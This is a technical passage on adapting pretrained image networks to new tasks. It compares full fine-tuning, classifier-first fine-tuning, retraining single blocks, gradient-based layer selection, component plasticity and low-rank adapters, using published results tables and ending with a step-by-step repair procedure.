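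Using an earlier layer will not remove a shortcut that is easy to read from every layer. The colour of a tissue stain, for example, may be even easier to read from an early layer than from a late one.

These methods also cannot supply a feature that the network never computed. If linear and attentive probes do badly at every layer despite enough labels, combining the layers is unlikely to help much. One VTAB-1k task, finding the position of a simple shape in a drawn image, comes close to this case. With the ResNet-50, a linear classifier on the last representation scored 40.4% and Head2Toe scored 64.9%. A network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 images reached 87.9%, and fine-tuning reached 94.8%. The two methods that trained the network's weights did much better, though part of the gap may be because Head2Toe's averaging hid some of the position information.

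## Choosing which layers to retrain

A network needs retraining when no classifier on its frozen layers does well enough. In the diagnostic table, this usually means that no layer learned the feature, or that the target images differ too much from the source images for the frozen layers to process them properly. The 2025 survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* gives the same reason for retraining on specialised medical tasks such as detecting rare diseases: a new classifier cannot change the representations it receives.

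Fine-tuning every layer can damage features that were already good, and the damage may not be apparent until the images change again.

### Fitting the classifier first

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traced the damage to the new classifier's random starting weights. While the classifier is still inaccurate, its errors also change the layers below. Those changes improve the features for images like the training images but affect the features for other images much less. The classifier then adjusts to the altered features and does badly on images whose features have changed less.

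For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. A pretrained layer computes the feature *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and a new last layer multiplies it by *v*. The feature is already ideal, since *v* = 2 gives the right output for every input. Now suppose *x*₂ is 0 in all the training examples.

If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are frozen, training ends at *v* = 2. If everything trains together from *v* = 0, *b*₁ and *v* both grow until their product is 2, while *b*₂ stays at 1 because it has no effect on the training examples. With very small steps, *b*₁² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at about *b*₁ = 1.6 and *v* = 1.25. The network now gives the right outputs for the training examples, but it gives 1.25 instead of 2 for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1.

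If *v* is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, there is no error and nothing changes. This suggests the remedy, which has two steps:

1. Freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to the last representation, using validation images to choose the strength of the penalty on its weights.
2. Attach this classifier to the network, unfreeze all the layers, and fine-tune, using validation images to choose the learning rate and when to stop.

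The first step takes little computing, so the whole procedure needs about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary fine-tuning and with a frozen network. In the table, "familiar" images come from the same source as the training images, and "shifted" images come from elsewhere. In Living-17, for example, the network learns "bear" from some kinds of bear and is then tested on others.

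| Training and shifted images | Familiar: fine-tuned | Familiar: frozen | Familiar: classifier first | Shifted: fine-tuned | Shifted: frozen | Shifted: classifier first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then STL (similar classes, another collection) | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 (a near-copy) | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
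| Entity-30 (new kinds within each class) | 93.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (new kinds of animal) | 97.1% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet (sketches, then other styles) | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW (satellite images, then other continents) | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all tests (6 familiar, 10 shifted) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

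Fitting the classifier first gave the best average on both kinds of image. On shifted images, the frozen network beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.9 points on average, but most of this gap came from three of the ten tests: DomainNet and two sets of unusual ImageNet pictures. It did worse than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1 and a close replica of the ImageNet test set, where the shift was small.

The frozen network also needs good features to outperform fine-tuning. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning on Living-17 scored 71% on shifted images and the frozen network scored 66%. When transfer fails, the network often lacks good features for the new task. Classifier-first fine-tuning is still a sensible default because it takes little extra compute and was rarely worse, but it is likely to help less when the probes did badly at every layer.

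Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning causes this damage, but their proof covers only a simplified network with two linear layers. The theorem applies throughout training, so stopping early should not help. In the experiments, fine-tuning scored 61.3% even when they used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point, while the frozen network scored 67.1%.

Their measurements on Living-17 only partly support the explanation. Fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by 0.0188 on average, only slightly more than those of shifted images (0.0167). But when the classifier was trained first, both moved at most about a seventeenth as far, as one would expect if a random classifier causes most of the movement.

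### Retraining one block

Another way to preserve good features is to freeze most of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time. They started with networks already trained for the task on source images, then used a small labelled set of target images, such as 1,000 damaged pictures from CIFAR-10. The table compares retraining the best single block with fine-tuning all the layers.

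| Dataset | What changed | No retraining | All layers | Best block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Damaged images | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | Damaged images | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | Kinds within each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | Kinds within each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels in reverse order | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
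| Waterbirds | Link between label and background | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | Link between label and sex | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The best block to retrain depended on what had changed. Before retraining, the scores for Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 50% that guessing would give on two balanced classes, so they are presumably worst-group accuracies. Retraining only the best block beats fine-tuning everything most clearly on CIFAR-Flip, where the old features are still ideal and only the classifier's outputs need rearranging. On Living-17 and Waterbirds, the advantage could be due to chance, given only three runs.

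Retraining the first block suits damaged images because new first-layer weights can cancel some kinds of damage. Suppose the damage multiplies the pixels *x* by a matrix *A*, as uniform darkening and some blurs do, and the first layer computes *Bx*. If the damage is reversible, changing the weights from *B* to *BA*⁻¹ gives *BA*⁻¹*Ax* = *Bx*, so the later layers receive the same values as they would from the undamaged image. For a picture at half brightness, this means doubling the weights. Retraining only the last layer may not be enough, because the first layer may already have set useful values to zero.

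Lee and colleagues also tested a CLIP transformer on microscope slides from a new hospital and satellite images from new regions. In the next table, "embedding" means the step that turns each patch of pixels into a token.

| What they retrained | Hospital slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
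| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |

The proposed explanation for the difference is that hospitals differ mainly in how their slides look, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent.

Compared with fine-tuning everything, retraining the wrong block can lose more accuracy than retraining the right one gains. On the hospital slides, retraining the last three blocks scored 4.8 points below fine-tuning everything. The loss was much larger when Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block and tried to repair the network by retraining another. With noise in the first of three blocks, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5% and retraining everything reached 87.8%, but retraining the third block reached only 48.0%. Fine-tuning everything is therefore safer than guessing a block when the cause of a failure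 is uncertain.

The experiment also shows that a successful repair does not always show where the fault is. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining the block before it restored accuracy to 92.0%, slightly higher than retraining the last layer itself did.

Retraining only part of a network is mainly useful when labels are scarce. For damaged CIFAR-10 images, retraining the first block had an advantage with one labelled image per class, but the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. Lee and colleagues' networks also had a trained classifier from the start. A task with new classes would require fitting a classifier first, as in the two-step procedure, and their experiments do not test doing this before retraining only part of the network.

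### Choosing the block automatically

The most reliable method Lee and colleagues tried was to retrain each block separately and compare the results on held-out target images. This requires one set of runs per block. Their cheaper method needs a single run and calculates a ratio for each group of weights:

relative gradient norm = ‖*g*‖ / ‖*θ*‖,

where *θ* is the list of weights and *g* is the gradient, the list of numbers showing how the loss responds to each of them. If one group has a gradient of length 0.2 and weights of length 10, its ratio is 0.02. A group with a gradient of length 0.3 and weights of length 50 has a ratio of 0.006, so the first group is under more pressure to change relative to its size. The program rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 at each pass over the data and multiplies the learning rate by them. Every group can still change, but those with small ratios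 change slowly.

This method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table above, but it beat the best single block only on Living-17, by 0.3 points. It scored 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 87.7% on CIFAR-Flip, compared with 82.8% and 93.8% for the best single block. A related method, which froze groups whose gradients were inconsistent between images, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

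*AdaGradSelect* (2025) also uses gradient norms to select blocks, but in small language models. It reports that updating as few as 10% of the blocks can come close to full fine-tuning. This makes gradients a plausible guide in transformers, but doesn't show how well they would work for images.

Freezing the later layers is even more important when there are no target labels. Lee and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the network to each new image by making its predictions more confident. On damaged ImageNet pictures, the original network scored 46.5%. Updating only the first block as the images arrived raised this to 49.0%, while updating every layer reduced it to 1.8%.

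### Whether probes can pick the block

There appears to be no published test of whether a probe's accuracy at each layer of an image network is a good guide to which block to retrain. Lee and colleagues selected blocks by retraining them and by using gradients, but did not compare either method with probes. A probe shows how easily a classifier can read a property from a layer, while the benefit of retraining that layer depends on whether changing it would help all the layers above it.

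On damaged pictures, probes on transformers did best in middle layers, or at least in earlier layers than usual, while the best block to retrain in Lee and colleagues' convolutional network was the first. Even after retraining, the first block's features may be poor for naming objects, but they give the rest of the network the input it needs. Because these results come from different networks, they do not prove that choosing by probe score would pick the wrong layer, but they are a good reason not to automatically retrain the layer with the highest or lowest score.

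The nearest example comes from a vision-language model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026) trained a model with 11 billion weights to judge the depth of floodwater around vehicles. They probed the eight layers where image information enters the language model and measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average depth.

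Before fine-tuning, *R*² was negative at all eight layers, so the probes didn't help identify which to retrain. After fine-tuning on about 610,000 synthetic images, it was −0.355 at layer 18 and 0.513 at layer 23. Fuad and colleagues used these scores, other measurements of the fine-tuned model, and a search over combinations to select five or six of the eight layers for lighter versions. This method therefore requires fine-tuning the model once before choosing which layers to retrain.

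The representations changed most in layers 13 to 22, before the jump in probe accuracy that showed where depth became readable. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, yet the fine-tuned model's average error was only 0.40 cm on synthetic test images. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the depth information from the start, and the language model had to learn to use it. This points to the fifth cause in the diagnostic table, good features that a later component does not use.

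Any method for selecting layers should also be compared with arbitrary choices, because an improvement after retraining the selected layers means little if most other selections would have improved accuracy as much. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) divided a network into seven groups of layers and tried all 35 ways of retraining three of them. The three groups its diagnostic had selected came 11th, no better than expected from a random choice. However, the diagnostic was not a linear probe, and the differences in accuracy were only about 0.2 percentage points.

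Probes can at least rule out some repairs. If a probe can read a feature at layer 8 but not at layer 12, it makes sense to retrain the layers after layer 8. If no probe finds the feature at any layer, retraining only the last few layers is unlikely to help. If probe accuracy on altered copies of source images falls from the first layers onwards, retraining the first block is worth trying first. These are inferences from how networks compute their outputs, and each needs a retraining run to confirm it.

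### Attention layers, normalisation and low-rank adapters

One can also retrain one type of component throughout the network. Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components*, compared attention, the two feed-forward steps and the two normalisation steps in vision transformers. They began by measuring how strongly each component responds to a change in its input, which they call plasticity:

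*P*(*f*) = average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ / ‖*x* − *y*‖,

where *x* comes from a pretraining image and *y* from a target image. If two inputs are 10 apart and the outputs are 15 apart, the ratio is 1.5. Attention had the highest plasticity, followed by the first and second feed-forward steps. The normalisation steps had values below 1, meaning that they reduced differences.

The researchers expected components with high plasticity to produce larger gradients and adapt more easily. They tested this with about 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a transformer with 86 million weights, retraining one type of component at a time. The table shows average accuracy. Its last two columns use different sets of four datasets and also average over learning rates.

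| Component | 11 datasets | 4 datasets, Adam optimiser | 4 datasets, 1,000 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 90.8% | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| First feed-forward step | 90.7% | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| Second feed-forward step | 90.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Normalisation before feed-forward | 89.9% | 79.4% | 93.4% |
| Normalisation before attention | 89.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |

Attention did best in every column, so it is a reasonable component to try first. But the differences are small, with only one point between the best and worst in the first column. Attention and the feed-forward steps also have far more trainable weights than normalisation, which may explain part of their lead. The gap is larger with Adam, partly because the normalisation steps were sensitive to the learning rate. That sensitivity is a practical disadvantage even if careful tuning would close the gap.

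Plasticity requires no labels, but it has limited use for diagnosis. The ranking was the same on all 11 datasets and also held in DINOv3, so calculating it for a new task would probably give the same result. It helps in choosing which type of component to retrain, but not at what depth.

Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, reduce the number of trainable weights further. They leave a layer's weight matrix *W* frozen and add the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer uses

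*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, *B* is 768 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 768, so the adapter has 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. It can change the layer's output along at most eight directions. The low rank limits overfitting and reduces the storage needed for a separate adapter for each task, but it may be too restrictive if the task needs many new features.

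Learning to estimate flood depth seems to have required few new directions. Fuad and colleagues used rank-16 adapters and found that a single direction dominated the changes in each. Those adapters were in the language model, so the result is only weak evidence of how much an image encoder would need to change.

There is little evidence on whether adapters work better than retraining existing weights. Odonnat and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from training normalisation steps with 28,000 weights, and cite 88.1% for LoRA with 400,000. The LoRA figure comes from another paper with its own settings, so the comparison mainly shows that more trainable weights do not guarantee higher accuracy. *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) notes that researchers had traditionally considered selecting existing weights less effective than adding new ones, but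 reports strong results from selecting different weights for each task. It is therefore worth comparing both approaches on the same validation images.

### When source features help little

Medical imaging is the best-known case where fine-tuning from ImageNet has helped less than expected. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Doctors look for small red dots in these photographs, whereas an ImageNet picture usually has one large subject. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 that started from random weights, pretrained weights, or random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones.

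| Training images | Random weights | Pretrained weights | Same average and spread only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 | Not reported |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| About 250,000 | 0.964 | 0.967 | Not reported |

Pretraining helped with 5,000 images, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000. With 10,000 images, pretraining gave a total gain of 0.015. Starting weights that matched only the average and spread of the pretrained weights gave 0.011 of that gain, although they kept none of the learned features. Much of the benefit came from a better starting scale for the weights, so a gain from pretraining is not by itself evidence that the source features suit the task.

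A convolutional network about a third the size of the ResNet-50, trained from random weights on 5,000 images, scored 0.936, better than the ResNet-50 trained from random weights but worse than the pretrained one. On chest X-rays, pretraining changed the ResNet-50's scores for five conditions by between −0.011 and 0.006, mostly less than the variation between runs.

The networks reused features mainly in their lowest layers. Reusing only the first layer's weights gave the largest single increase in training speed, and filters calculated from a formula for edges worked as well as the pretrained ones. Raghu and colleagues also kept the lower half of a ResNet-50, halved the width of the upper half, and trained the whole network, which matched ordinary fine-tuning.

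This is consistent with the result for hospital slides, where the best part to retrain was the very first step. Lee and colleagues' network had already learned to recognise tumours in slides from other hospitals, so only the appearance of the slides was new. The retina networks had not been trained on images of the disease, so their upper layers had to learn it.

These comparisons predate the large networks now pretrained on medical images. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) repeats the concern that ImageNet features match medical images poorly, especially grey-scale ones, which makes medical pretraining an obvious alternative. But medical networks can have their own weaknesses, such as the hospital signatures in pathology models. The choice depends on the task. Researchers can compare a general network and a medical one with little computation by fitting the same probes to both, with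 the same labels, and testing them on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. If the general network does as well, there is little reason to prefer the medical one just for its pretraining.

### From diagnosis to repair

The following procedure uses retraining runs to test what the diagnosis suggests.

1. Besides the usual training, validation and test images, reserve a set from later dates, other cameras or other hospitals, and do not use it for any decision.
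2. Check that a new classifier on the last representation, an earlier layer or all the patches is not good enough. Keep the best of these as the baseline.
3. Fit a classifier to the last representation of the frozen network and use it as the starting point for every retraining run.
4. Retrain the block that the diagnosis suggests: the first block for changed image statistics, or the layers after the peak for a feature that was lost later. If no layer ever learned the feature, start with the whole network.
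5. Run the alternatives too, including each of the other blocks, the whole network and, in a transformer, attention alone or low-rank adapters. With four blocks, three learning rates and three random seeds, the blocks alone take 36 runs. If that is too many, use the relative gradient norm in a single run for each learning rate.
6. Choose by validation accuracy. If two options differ by less than the variation between seeds, take the one that changes fewer weights.
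7. Fit new probes to every layer of the repaired network, with the same images and settings as before.
8. Test the repaired network and the baseline once on the reserved images, and report accuracy separately for each camera, hospital or other group.

Step 7 needs new probes, because retraining may have changed the representation the old ones were fitted to. The new probes also help explain the improvement. If retraining the first block corrected for dim light, probe accuracy should rise at early layers and stay higher through the network. If retraining the later layers preserved a feature they used to discard, probe accuracy should be unchanged up to the layer where it used to peak and no longer fall after it.

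Probe accuracy should not change below the first retrained layer. If it does, the frozen layers have changed. A common reason in convolutional networks is that some normalisation layers store running averages of their inputs, which continue to update during training even when the weights are frozen.

Any probes for shortcuts are also worth repeating after retraining. If a probe now identifies the hospital more accurately, the network may have learned more about the hospital along with the disease, which makes the results on the reserved images especially important.

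Suppose the shop with the phone pictures has two candidates. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 91% on test pictures from the phone models it trained on and 78% on pictures from new models. Classifier-first fine-tuning scores 90% and 85%, and the baseline scores 71% and 70%. With 400 pictures in each set, the one-point difference on familiar phones could easily be chance, but the seven-point difference on new phones probably is not. The shop should use the classifier-first network and collect new pictures for its next test, because it has used the reserved ones to choose between the candidates.
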